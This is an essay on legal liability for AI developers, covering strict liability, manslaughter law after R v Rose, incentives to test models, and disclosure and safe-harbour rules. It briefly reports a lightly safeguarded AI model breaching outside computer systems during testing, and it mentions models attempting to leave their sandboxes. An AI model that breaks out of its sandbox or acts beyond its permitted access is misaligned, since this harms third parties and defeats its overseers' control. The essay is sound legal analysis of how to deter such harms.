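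In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, the Florida chatbot case, the judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas and expressions it contained. European law draws a similar line between software and information. That line would be hard to draw for the medicines chatbot, where the alleged defect is that the words of a warning are missing.

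The AI LEAD Act would settle the classification nationwide by treating AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would allow federal claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue. The bill will lapse unless it is enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

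### AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts apply a stricter rule to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain very dangerous even when everyone takes care. Someone who carries out an "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activity must usually pay for the harm that makes it dangerous, whatever precautions they took. (England's nearest equivalent, from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), concerns dangerous things that escape from land and does not cover personal injury, so it would not help the chatbot's patient.)

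Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and their safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro's main example is an OpenAI test of an advanced model with few safeguards, which led to at least four breaches of outside systems. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for one of them, at Hugging Face. Under Porcaro's rule, victims would not have to prove what OpenAI knew, and juries would not have to study AI research to decide what precautions were reasonable. The company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for the whole loss.

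Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine traditionally concerns physical harm, not stolen data or lost money. Section 20 of the American Law Institute's Restatement also requires a highly significant risk that remains despite reasonable care, and excludes activities in common use. The Restatement's commentary treats electricity supply as common, even where one company provides it, because wires run to most people's homes. Courts could likewise treat a popular chatbot as in common use, even though only a few companies build the most advanced models. Running a hacking agent with few safeguards and a live internet connection is a much better candidate for strict liability.

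Supporters of strict liability also argue that negligence law does too little to limit how much of a dangerous activity a company carries out. A court in a negligence case usually asks whether the company took reasonable precautions, not whether it should have released the model. Strict liability makes the company pay even for harm that occurs despite those precautions, which gives it a reason to release fewer models or delay them.

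Ramakrishnan objects that this reasoning overlooks benefits to third parties. For example, an Anthropic model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Fixing these flaws protects people who have never paid Anthropic.

Suppose a model earns its developer £5 million a year and gives the public £50 million a year in benefits the developer isn't paid for, but causes £8 million a year of harm that reasonable care cannot prevent. Society gains £47 million a year. Under strict liability the developer loses £3 million a year and withdraws the model, whereas under negligence it keeps the model available. If the public benefits were only £1 million a year, society would lose £2 million a year. Strict liability would then remove a harmful model that negligence would probably leave on the market.

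The choice therefore depends partly on how large the benefits are, which is very difficult to measure. The objection is strongest for general-purpose models with many uses, and weaker for a dangerous activity whose benefits a company could obtain more safely. Governments can also pay for the benefits or spread the cost of the injuries. In 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine market, Congress created a compensation scheme for people injured by vaccines. The scheme is financed by a tax on each dose, and claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

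Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a private test result would have little effect on whether the developer had to pay. A developer that hid a serious fault would owe the same compensatory damages for the same injury as one that had run every available test. The hidden result could still expose the developer to punitive damages, which many US states allow when a defendant consciously disregarded a serious risk.

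## Whether the rule would discourage testing

Under the hybrid standard, a developer's knowledge can add to its liability, so the developer may be safer if it knows less. The firm behind the medicines chatbot could face prosecution because its staff ran 2,000 conversations and counted 40 missing warnings. If they had run none, the knowledge clause would not have added to the firm's liability. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the firm to test less.

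Ramakrishnan has the same worry about tort liability for AI, and for that reason calls such liability "in certain respects perverse". The rule on wilful blindness only partly answers the worry, because it does not cover a developer that never suspected a fault. The objection therefore depends mainly on how a court would treat a developer that should have run a test and did not.

### The optometrist who missed the swelling

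The closest English authority is the Court of Appeal's 2017 manslaughter decision in *Honey Maria Rose v R*, usually called *R v Rose*. In February 2012 Honey Rose, an optometrist at a Boots shop in Ipswich, gave seven-year-old Vincent Barker a routine eye test. An assistant had already photographed the backs of his eyes. Rose recorded no concerns and suggested another appointment in a year. Five months later Vincent fell ill at school and died the same evening of acute hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain.

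The photographs showed a swollen optic nerve. A consultant who reviewed them said that any competent optometrist would have sent Vincent to hospital urgently, and surgeons could have treated him at any time before his final collapse. Optometrists have a statutory duty to examine the inside of the eye. The prosecution said that Rose had not examined Vincent's eyes properly, and should have looked at the photographs and referred him.

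Gross negligence manslaughter requires a breach of a duty of care that causes a death, and conduct bad enough to deserve punishment. It must also have been reasonably foreseeable that the breach created a "serious and obvious risk of death". The trial judge told the jurors to consider whether the risk would have been obvious to a competent optometrist who knew what Rose would have known if she had done her duty. They convicted her in 2016, and she received a two-year suspended prison sentence.

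The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. According to the Law Gazette's report, it held that a court must assess the risk using the knowledge available at the time of the breach and ignore what the defendant would have known but for that breach. Vincent had come for a routine check, with nothing in his history to suggest a serious illness. A competent optometrist who had not yet examined him would have known only that signs of a dangerous disease might go unnoticed without a proper examination. The court held that this possibility was not an obvious risk of death. It might have decided differently if Vincent had had symptoms pointing to a life-threatening condition.

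The Court of Appeal was worried about other professionals. *Optometrist's gross negligence manslaughter conviction quashed by the Court of Appeal*, by Rose's barrister, Stern (2017), quotes the court as saying that the trial judge's approach would make people guilty of manslaughter for carelessly omitting routine eye and blood tests that would have revealed fatal conditions, even when nobody could have foreseen an obvious risk of death. The court refused the prosecution's application to take the case to the Supreme Court, according to *Acquittal stands for Honey Rose* (2017), a report from the AOP, the optometrists' professional association. The court repeated the rule a year later in *Winterton v Regina*.

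### Negligent ignorance

Under the decision, an optometrist who looks at the photographs, sees the swelling and carelessly does nothing could be guilty of manslaughter, but one who never looks could not. Mullock (2018) criticises this in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*. She argues that the court subtly changed the established test by requiring that the risk was actually obvious to the defendant, not just that it ought to have been. In complicated cases, a professional who negligently fails to assess a risk now seems to escape liability because of that failure.

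Other scholars support the court. In *Why Criminal Responsibility for Negligence Cannot Be Indirect*, Greenberg (2021) argues that what counts as a risk should depend on the evidence the defendant had. This test is still objective, because the court decides what that evidence showed. In one of Greenberg's examples, Marie Curie's work with radiation put her life in serious danger, but the danger was not obvious given what people knew at the time. Greenberg does not think this reasoning applies to civil negligence, which does not require the same degree of fault.

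The court's reasoning is persuasive for an individual facing a manslaughter charge. Suppose a hundred optometrists each skip the same examination, and one of the hundred patients has a hidden fatal condition. All of them behaved equally badly on the same information, and it would be harsh to convict one of manslaughter because of a condition she could not have known about without the examination. Mullock's criticism has more force where the defendant is a company that sets a policy on how much to test a product for thousands of people. The company can predict that skipping a standard test will sometimes leave a serious fault in place.

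The Court of Appeal also said that it did not condone Rose's negligence, and that the breach was a matter for her regulator. The General Optical Council later suspended her for nine months, according to the law firm CMS's article *Optometrist cleared of gross negligence manslaughter by the Court of Appeal*. The council treated the inadequate examination as the most serious part of her misconduct, though it also found dishonest record-keeping. No British regulator has similar powers over AI developers in general, so a developer that escaped conviction under *Rose* might face no public sanction.

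### Facts that only an omitted test would reveal

Section 2A(3) of the Road Traffic Act requires courts to consider the circumstances of which a competent and careful driver "could be expected to be aware". It is unclear whether these words include facts that the accused would have discovered only by running a test.

The words must include some facts that the accused never noticed, such as a visibly bald tyre. Defects that cannot be seen just by looking are harder. *Strong*, which concerned a corroded car, and *Roberts and George*, which concerned a lorry that lost a wheel, both suggest that the words cover what a driver would notice in the ordinary course of driving, not everything that a careful inspection would reveal.

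A prosecutor could reply that testing is part of a developer's ordinary work. Running 2,000 conversations takes far more effort than glancing at a tyre, but a competent firm would not release a medicines chatbot without testing its warnings, just as a competent driver would not set off without looking through the windscreen. On this reading, the imagined developer knows the results of the tests that competent developers normally run, whether or not the defendant ran them.

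*Rose* can be distinguished to some extent. The main complaint against Rose was that she had not looked, and it would be odd to judge how dangerous that omission seemed by what she would have seen if she had looked. A developer's offence would be the release, by which time a competent developer would already have the test results. But the prosecution also blamed Rose for failing to refer Vincent to hospital, which was a later step too, and the court still refused to treat her as knowing what the photographs showed.

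If Parliament copied the driving test word for word, a court would probably follow *Strong* and *Rose* and acquit a developer that had not tested. Parliament could avoid this by providing that a competent developer is taken to know what standard tests would have revealed, much as *Borel* does for American manufacturers.

Sometimes the failure to take a precaution is dangerous in itself. Gillespie (2017), a barrister writing about the effect of *Rose* on health and safety cases, points out that failing to guard machinery or to separate pedestrians from traffic often creates an obvious risk of death. An AI developer might be in that position if it set an agent to break into computers without checking whether its sandbox was connected to the internet. A competent developer would see the danger without knowing what the check would have shown. But for most products, including the medicines chatbot,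 skipping a test would leave only a possibility that something was wrong.

### What a developer would pay

Suppose a developer is about to release a system that has a 20% chance of containing a particular hazard. If the hazard is present and left unfixed, it will cause £50 million of harm. A fix costs £10 million, and a test that reveals whether the hazard is present costs £1 million.

If the developer tests the system and fixes any hazard it finds, the average cost is

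£1m + (0.2 × £10m) = £3m

If it releases the system untested, the expected harm is

0.2 × £50m = £10m

Fixing every system without testing would also cost £10 million, because the developer would pay for the fix even when nothing was wrong. Testing first is therefore best for society, saving £7 million on average.

The developer, however, will compare only the costs that it has to pay itself. The table shows these costs under four rules:

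- Under an actual-knowledge rule, the developer pays for the harm only if it knew about the hazard.
- Under a hybrid rule that counts standard tests, it also pays if a test that competent developers normally run would have revealed the hazard.
- The hybrid rule read as in *Rose* leaves out the results of tests that the developer did not run.
- Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whatever it knew.

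| Rule | Developer's cost if it does not test | Developer's cost if it tests and fixes | Cheaper choice for the developer | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | £0 | £3m | Do not test | £10m |
| Hybrid, counting standard tests | £10m | £3m | Test and fix | £0 |
| Hybrid, read as in *Rose* | £0 | £3m | Do not test | £10m |
| Strict liability | £10m | £3m | Test and fix | £0 |

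Testing and then ignoring a hazard costs £11 million under all four rules, so the developer never chooses it. The objection is correct about the actual-knowledge rule and about the hybrid rule read as in *Rose*. Under both, the developer saves £3 million by not testing, and the public suffers £10 million of expected harm. Once the results of standard tests count under the rule, not testing costs the developer £7 million more than testing.

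### Tests that go beyond the standard

The hybrid rule still gives developers no reason to run an unusual test. Suppose the system might also contain a second hazard, with the same probability and costs, that only a new and advanced method would reveal. Competent developers do not normally use this method, so a developer that skips it pays nothing under the hybrid rule, while one that uses it and fixes what it finds pays £3 million on average. Under strict liability, the developer would use the method, because it would otherwise pay £10 million.

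So the rule discourages only the tests that a competent developer would not be expected to run, and discouraging those may do less harm than it seems. Suppose the advanced test costs £1 million and would also help the developer improve its product, a benefit worth £2 million. If courts disregarded what the developer knew, it would run the test, keep the benefit and ignore any hazard. With the knowledge clause, it would have to fix the hazard or pay for the harm, which would raise the average cost of the test to £3 million, so it would not run the test. The public would be no worse off, because the developer would have ignored any hazard the test revealed.

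If the benefit is worth £4 million, the developer runs the test with or without the clause. The clause then makes the public safer, because the developer has to deal with what it finds.

The public does lose if the developer would have acted on some results voluntarily. An advanced test might reveal several faults, most of them cheap to fix and one very expensive. Without the clause, a responsible company might run the test and repair only the cheap faults. The clause might lead it to avoid the test because of the expensive fault, and then none would be repaired. The public also loses if the company would have published a new method that other developers could use. The objection to the hybrid rule is strongest in these two cases.

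### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the test finds every hazard and never raises a false alarm, that the fix works completely, and that everyone knows which tests are standard. It also assumes that the developer cares only about its average costs, has no insurance, can afford to pay £50 million, and always has to pay when it is liable. Changing some of these demanding assumptions weakens the case for the hybrid rule.

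The rule's effect on testing depends mostly on enforcement. If only some victims discover the cause of their injuries and sue successfully, the developer pays only part of the £10 million cost of an untested release. Testing is then worthwhile for the developer only if it would otherwise pay more than 30% of that cost. Claims over an omitted test may be especially hard to win, because the claimant must show what the test would have revealed. An expert could run the test later, but only if the developer still had the version of the model that caused the harm.

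A small company may also be unable to pay full damages. A start-up with £10 million can lose no more than that, so an untested release costs it only £2 million on average. It would save money by not testing, even under strict liability. In this example, testing is cheaper only for a company with more than £15 million to lose. A criminal offence could partly solve this problem, since the prospect of prison might influence managers even if their company has little money.

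Imperfect tests make less difference to the developer's decision. If the test finds 80% of hazards, testing and fixing costs £2.6 million and leaves £2 million of expected harm. The developer pays for that remaining harm under strict liability but not under the hybrid rule, because a standard test would not have revealed the hazards that cause it. Testing is much cheaper under either rule than an untested release, which would cost £10 million under strict liability and £8 million under the hybrid rule. But under the hybrid rule, people injured by hazards the test missed receive no compensation.

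### Economic research on liability and information

The main economics paper on this problem is Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), Shavell found that strict liability leads people to obtain the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. The effect of a negligence rule depends on its details, especially whether a court considers only the precautions the defendant took or also the defendant's decision about whether to find out about the risk.

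The table shows the same pattern. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm, so its interests match society's. The hybrid rule works for standard tests only if a court can count the decision not to test against the developer.

In another 1992 paper that Bajtelsmit and Thistle discuss, Kaplow and Shavell identified the opposite danger, that negligence could encourage too much investigation. Suppose the £10 million fix reduces the harm from £50 million to £15 million instead of removing it. Testing and fixing then leaves £3 million of expected harm, so the test benefits society only if it costs less than £5 million. But a developer that tests and fixes has met the standard of care and does not pay for the remaining harm, so it would be willing to spend up to £8 million on the test. A rule that counts what defendants should have known could therefore encourage wasteful testing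 as well as ignorance.

Both 1992 papers assumed nobody had insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle included it and found that a company may prefer not to know about a risk even when the information is free. A company that does not know whether its product is dangerous can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates and learns the product is dangerous, it may face a much higher total cost. Insurance does not remove all incentive to be careful, because insurers often raise the premium after a claim. But a developer with generous cover might have less reason to test than the table suggests.

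### The foreseeability paradox

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane applies a similar concern to AI. Ordinary people cannot predict how an AI system will fail, because it does not make mistakes the way humans do. In one of Rane's examples, an image classifier seemed to recognise wolves very well, but researchers found that it had learned to detect snow, which appeared in the background of most wolf photographs. Only careful investigation can reveal such a fault. The paradox is that the companies best able to investigate have the least incentive to do so, since the results could show that a harm was foreseeable.

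Rane's solution is to place the burden of proof on the developer. A court would presume that an AI system behaves less predictably than a person, and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed studies of how its model behaves, with evidence from independent testers who had tried it on a representative range of real uses. A developer that had done no tests would have no evidence to rebut them.

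This would change the result in the table in much the same way as counting standard tests. A developer that released an untested system would probably lose in court, so avoiding tests would no longer protect it. A practical advantage of Rane's approach is that the victim would not have to prove what an omitted test would have shown. But the approach would be much harder to justify in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove guilt. It is also unclear how far a developer could protect itself by publishing a bad result. If the chatbot firm published its 40 failures and released the chatbot unchanged, it would have disclosed the danger without reducing it.

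Rane also overstates developers' secrecy, claiming that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their models could go wrong. But Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published reports on its models' attempts to leave their sandboxes. Some developers evidently have reasons to test and publish that outweigh the legal risk, such as reassuring customers and regulators.

### Evidence that liability changes testing

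There is little direct evidence about how liability affects investigation, and none of it measures how much AI developers test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, reports that companies in cyber insurance sometimes bury the findings of forensic investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Insurers and their customers may prefer to spend money on lawyers instead of safety engineers. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently.

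That evidence supports the objection, but it concerns investigations after a security breach. By then the harm has occurred and a lawsuit may be likely, so the findings can do little for the company and can help the other side. A developer that tests before release can still fix any fault it finds and avoid the harm.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that transparency reduces liability for responsible developers, based on case studies from other industries, including nuclear energy and cybersecurity. When researchers report a software flaw privately, for example, the developer has time to repair it before the public learns about it. This may well be true for a company that finds a fault it can fix, but it is less reassuring for one whose tests reveal a serious fault that nobody knows how to remove.

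Doctors who fear a claim over a missed diagnosis sometimes order more tests than the patient needs, a practice known as defensive medicine. They can be liable for failing to test, whereas the companies in the cyber insurance example have more to fear from what an investigation finds. This contrast is consistent with the calculation above but falls well short of proving that AI developers would respond in the same way.

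### A duty to test

The most direct remedy is to make failure to test a breach in its own right. A regulator could then act before anyone was injured, and would not have to prove that the danger was obvious. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on how to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

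Such a duty also helps define the standard tests on which the hybrid rule depends. Otherwise, courts would have to work out from industry practice which tests are standard. Lawfare notes that American courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, and *Catastrophic Liability* suggests that they could use the voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects courts to ask only whether a company used well-established safety practices.

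However, if the standard depends only on what companies usually do, the industry can keep it low. A company that publishes a better test may increase its own liability and its competitors', because every competent developer may then be expected to run that test. An American court rejected such a standard in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat case that *Operational Agency* compares with AI. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could expect developers to run a cheap and effective test before it became common practice.

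A legal duty to test can also lead to weak tests. A company that has to test its medicines chatbot might choose easy questions, record a good result and release the chatbot. The company might also test too late. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites the evaluator METR's argument that testing shortly before release is inadequate, because some risks arise earlier, while a company is developing a model or using it internally. A useful duty would therefore have to specify when to test and how realistic the tests must be, and a regulator would have to update these requirements often.

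### A duty to disclose

Disclosure rules, such as the information offences in the Automated Vehicles Act, deal with companies that hide bad results. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

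Neither law would help much with the medicines chatbot. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, while the chatbot injures about two people a month, one at a time. The law also lets each developer write its own framework, which the developer must then follow, so it does not prescribe standard tests.

Without a duty to test, a duty to disclose can discourage testing further, because a company that must publish a bad result has one more reason not to obtain it. The two duties therefore need to go together, as they do to some extent under the European rules, which require developers to evaluate their models and report serious incidents.

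Protection for whistleblowers makes concealment riskier. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and British employment law gives broader protection, covering workers who make a qualifying report about a danger to someone's health or safety. An engineer at the chatbot firm could reveal the 40 failures, or an email in which a manager cancelled a test for fear of what it might show, but not the results of a test that was never run. In the calculation above, more reports would increase the proportion of harm for which the developer had to pay, perhaps above the 30% at which testing becomes worthwhile.

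### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. For example, the federal RISE Act, a 2025 bill separate from New York's RAISE Act, offered immunity in return for disclosure. Rane would offer such protection only in extraordinary or low-risk cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against giving companies blanket immunity once they are certified as meeting a standard, because certification would be a cruder check on risk than liability insurance.

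The effect of immunity depends on its conditions. If a law gave the developer in the calculation complete immunity once it had tested its system and published the result, its cheapest option would be to spend £1 million on the test and leave any hazard in place. The public would still face £10 million of expected harm, unless the published result persuaded people not to use the system. If the immunity also required the developer to fix what it found, the developer would spend £3 million on average and the hazard would be gone.

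A safe harbour of the second kind adds little for standard tests, because the hybrid rule already makes testing and fixing the cheapest choice. It can remove a reason to avoid advanced tests, but it does not make them worthwhile, since a developer that never runs one pays nothing under the hybrid rule. To get advanced tests run, the government would have to impose strict liability for the hazards they reveal, subsidise them, or have a body such as the AI Security Institute run them. If the institute reported a hazard to the developer, the knowledge clause would apply to any later decision to release the system.

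## Applying the driving test to developers, premise by premise

The argument for judging AI developers by the dangerous-driving test rests on six premises:

1. A court can identify a competent and careful developer with whom to compare the defendant.
2. A private test result is a "circumstance" that the court can treat this imagined developer as knowing.
3. The danger would be obvious to that developer once it knew the result.
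4. A prosecutor can prove that someone at the company knew the result, and the law treats that person's knowledge as the company's.
5. The rule does not discourage companies from testing.
6. "Obvious" is the right threshold for harms that are often only foreseeable.

The hardest parts are identifying the competent developer and justifying the word "obvious". The other premises mostly hold if Parliament drafts the rule carefully.

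### The competent and careful developer

Before driving alone, a person in Britain must pass a theory test and a practical test. Drivers should also know the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road. Ormerod and Laird (2018) explain in *Road traffic offences*, an earlier edition of their chapter, that breaking the Code does not always amount to dangerous driving but helps to show what to expect of a competent driver. Most jurors also drive. AI developers need no licence and have no official equivalent of the Highway Code, and few jurors have trained a model.

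*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes a "reasonably prudent AI modeler" who knows the techniques in common use but not the latest research. Everyone who builds models, from unpaid hobbyists to paid experts, would have to meet this standard. Choi thinks developers may come to agree on good practice, because they form a small community and their commercial systems use similar methods. But he warns that people have tried for years to define reasonable practice in ordinary software development, with little success.

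A single standard for all developers would be too broad. A firm that builds a medicines chatbot should know about drug interactions, and a firm that builds a coding agent should know how agents escape from sandboxes. Parliament could compare each developer with a competent and careful developer of the same kind of system, much as it compares police drivers with a constable who has taken the same course.

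### Could existing standards fill the gap?

The largest developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies shared commitments to test whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability, to protect it from theft and misuse if it is, and to stop development or deployment if those protections are inadequate. A court could reasonably infer that a competent developer of frontier models does these things.

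The frameworks give much less help in deciding how much danger is too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, and that nobody carries out standardised external audits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies had since published fuller frameworks, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from other high-risk industries.

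New laws largely build on these documents. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that California's and New York's do, as does the EU's code of practice for the companies that sign it. From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including risk thresholds and review before deployment (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois is also the first state to require annual audits by outsiders, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

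Each company is still judged by a framework it wrote itself, whereas nobody would judge drivers by promises they had made about their own driving. A cautious company could therefore break the law by missing a demanding target, while a careless one complies by meeting a weak target.

A company's own rules can still be good evidence against it. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed American court decisions and found that when a company departs from its own safety practice, this can help to prove negligence if the departure increased the risk. One of the cases it cites, *Commonwealth v Angelo Todesca Corp* (2006), was a criminal prosecution over a fatal accident involving a lorry that had no working reversing alarm, although its owner's safety policy required one.

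Technical standards have a similar gap. The best-known ones, such as the NIST framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, describe how an organisation should identify risks, run tests and record decisions, but they do not specify an acceptable failure rate for a medicines chatbot. Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI standards have arrived unusually early, before engineers have settled on good practice or learned from many accidents. They expect courts to use these standards as evidence, not as the definition of reasonable care. In the older cases they surveyed, complying with a standard almost never settled liability.

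The most recent addition is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six technology companies signed at the White House in late September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the approach as self-regulation, though the accord states that its steps might later become law.

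By late 2026, a court could say quite a lot about how a competent developer behaves. Such a developer tests a system before release, records the results, sends bad ones to someone with the power to delay the release, and lets outsiders check its work. A court would find it much harder to say how much danger that developer would accept. For some applications another profession can provide the answer, as pharmacists could for the medicines chatbot, but no profession can yet do so for an agent that may break out of its sandbox.

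### When competent developers disagree

Choi suggests that, while practice is changing so quickly, the law might treat developers like doctors, who can usually defend themselves by showing that they followed an established school of practice. English law has a similar rule. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, although since 1997 judges have been able to reject a practice that has no logical basis.

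The word "obvious" would have much the same effect in a criminal trial. If competent and careful developers honestly disagree about what a test result means, the prosecution can hardly prove that the danger would have been obvious to them. Uncertainty about the standard would therefore usually lead to an acquittal. This would protect defendants from arbitrary convictions, but also make the offence weakest against new kinds of hazard, where experts disagree most.

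An official code would help. Under section 38 of the Road Traffic Act, breaking the Highway Code is not in itself an offence, but either side can rely on a breach as evidence in a criminal or civil case. Parliament could give an AI code the same status. A public body would write it, listing the tests that competent developers run on each kind of system and, where the evidence allowed, the failure rates those developers would accept. The code would need frequent revision and would be of little use for a system its drafters had not imagined.

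### Who should judge?

Judges in driving cases are wary of expert opinion on whether driving was dangerous, as the first *Milton* appeal showed. In an AI case, experts would have to explain what the test measured, how other developers test similar systems and what a given failure rate means in ordinary use.

A danger can be obvious to a specialist even if jurors need a week of expert evidence to understand it. Any competent optometrist would have seen that something was wrong in the photographs of Vincent Barker's eyes, though most jurors would not. Once experts have explained what a competent developer knows, jurors can decide whether the danger would have been obvious to that developer.

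Independent experts would be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier models work for, or are funded by, the companies that build them. Judges would also have to control what experts said. Hurwitz and Lu found that American courts have excluded experts who mentioned a standard without explaining how it applied to the case.

A regulator with its own technical staff could take the less serious cases and impose financial penalties, which companies could appeal to a specialist tribunal. Britain already has a model in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, where economists and other specialists sit alongside a legally qualified chair. A jury is better suited to the few cases serious enough for a conviction.

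### Results, proof and incentives

A test result can be a "circumstance", but *Webster* leaves some doubt about this, so a new statute should name test results expressly.

Not every bad result would make the danger obvious to someone who knew the result, just as not every engine noise makes a car obviously unsafe. The argument does not require that. The chatbot firm's 40 missing warnings probably meet the test, because the mistakes can kill and a cheap database check would catch most of them. The slightly worse score that Anthropic accepted for Mythos 5 probably does not.

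Company records can often prove what staff knew, and prosecutors have begun to demand them. In April 2025 a gunman who had used ChatGPT opened fire at Florida State University. A year later the state began a criminal investigation of OpenAI and demanded its internal policies and training materials on users' threats, as well as charts showing who ran the company on three dates (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). The charts could help prosecutors work out whose knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI denied responsibility (Fortune, 2026). The state also sued the company in June and asked for an injunction in September (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026).

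Florida's criminal theory is that OpenAI may have aided the gunman, which makes the company's guilt depend on his crime. *Loukes* shows that making guilt depend on the user's crime can work badly when the user does not know about the danger. This is another reason to make the release itself an offence.

The premise about testing holds for standard tests if courts count the results a developer should have had. The rule would still discourage developers from running some of the more advanced tests.

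### Why "obvious" is a poor threshold for compensation

Suppose the medicines chatbot had missed two warnings in 2,000 conversations instead of 40. At that rate, it would miss about 50 warnings in 50,000 conversations a month. If one in 500 missed warnings led to an injury costing £50,000, the expected loss would be £5,000 a month. Suppose a simple fix costing £1,000 a month would prevent 90% of this harm, or £4,500 a month.

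A reasonable firm would install the fix, so a patient injured because the firm had not would have a good claim in negligence. But a failure rate of one in 1,000 might be no worse than a careful pharmacist's, so few people would call the chatbot obviously dangerous. If civil claimants had to prove an obvious danger, this patient would receive nothing, even though the harm was foreseeable and the firm could have prevented it cheaply.

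An Illinois bill, *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would restrict claims in a similar way. It would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore avoid liability for a catastrophe by publishing those documents. OpenAI supported the bill (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The state Senate sent it back to a procedural committee in May.

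An "obvious" threshold would protect developers less than that, but it would still leave many victims of ordinary carelessness without compensation. Civil courts should therefore keep foreseeability and reasonable care as the test for compensation.

### Where the higher threshold fits

Punishment should require more serious fault than compensation does. Any carelessness can justify making a company pay for the injury it caused, but a criminal conviction publicly condemns the company. Parliament also distinguished between degrees of fault when it created separate offences of careless and dangerous driving.

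The threshold could also determine when a court awards punitive damages. Many American states now require conscious disregard of a serious risk before a court can award them. English courts rarely award them, and since *Rookes v Barnard* (1964) have done so in only a few situations, such as when a defendant calculated that its profit from a wrong would exceed the compensation it would have to pay. A private test result could help prove either conscious disregard or such a calculation. If a legislature adopted the hybrid standard instead, courts could award punitive damages whenever the danger was obvious on the facts the company knew. The patient's ordinary compensation would not depend on meeting this threshold.

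A third use is to increase a regulator's penalty. A company that broke a testing rule might face a modest fine, but a much higher maximum if results it held made the danger obvious. There is a precedent in the Sentencing Council's *Corporate manslaughter* guideline, which gives a range of £180,000 to £20 million for an organisation whose gross failings cause a death. Under the guideline, an offence is usually more serious the more foreseeable a serious injury was, and a failure to heed employees' warnings is relevant. Even £20 million might not deter a company that earns billions of pounds a year, so a penalty for AI developers should probably depend on turnover.

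### Punishing developers who did not see the risk

The hybrid standard lets a court punish a developer that knew the facts but sincerely believed its system was safe. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that punishing carelessness can be fair if the person had the capacity and a fair opportunity to take care. A developer with a bad test result has that opportunity, because it can investigate, repair the system or delay the release.

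Companies also have strong reasons to persuade themselves that a product is ready. Competitors are about to release theirs, investors expect growth, and staff have worked on the system for months. If sincere optimism were a defence, it would protect the companies that were best at explaining away their own evidence. Asking whether a company "saw" a risk is also artificial when one team had doubts, another was confident and the directors discussed the matter only briefly. It is clearer to ask what a competent developer would have concluded from the same results.

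Opponents can reply that people deserve punishment for the choices they make, and a person who did not recognise a danger did not choose to impose it. The House of Lords relied on a similar principle when it quashed the convictions of the boys who set fire to the newspapers. This principle has less force for a company with expert staff than for an 11-year-old, but it still applies to an individual engineer who might go to prison.

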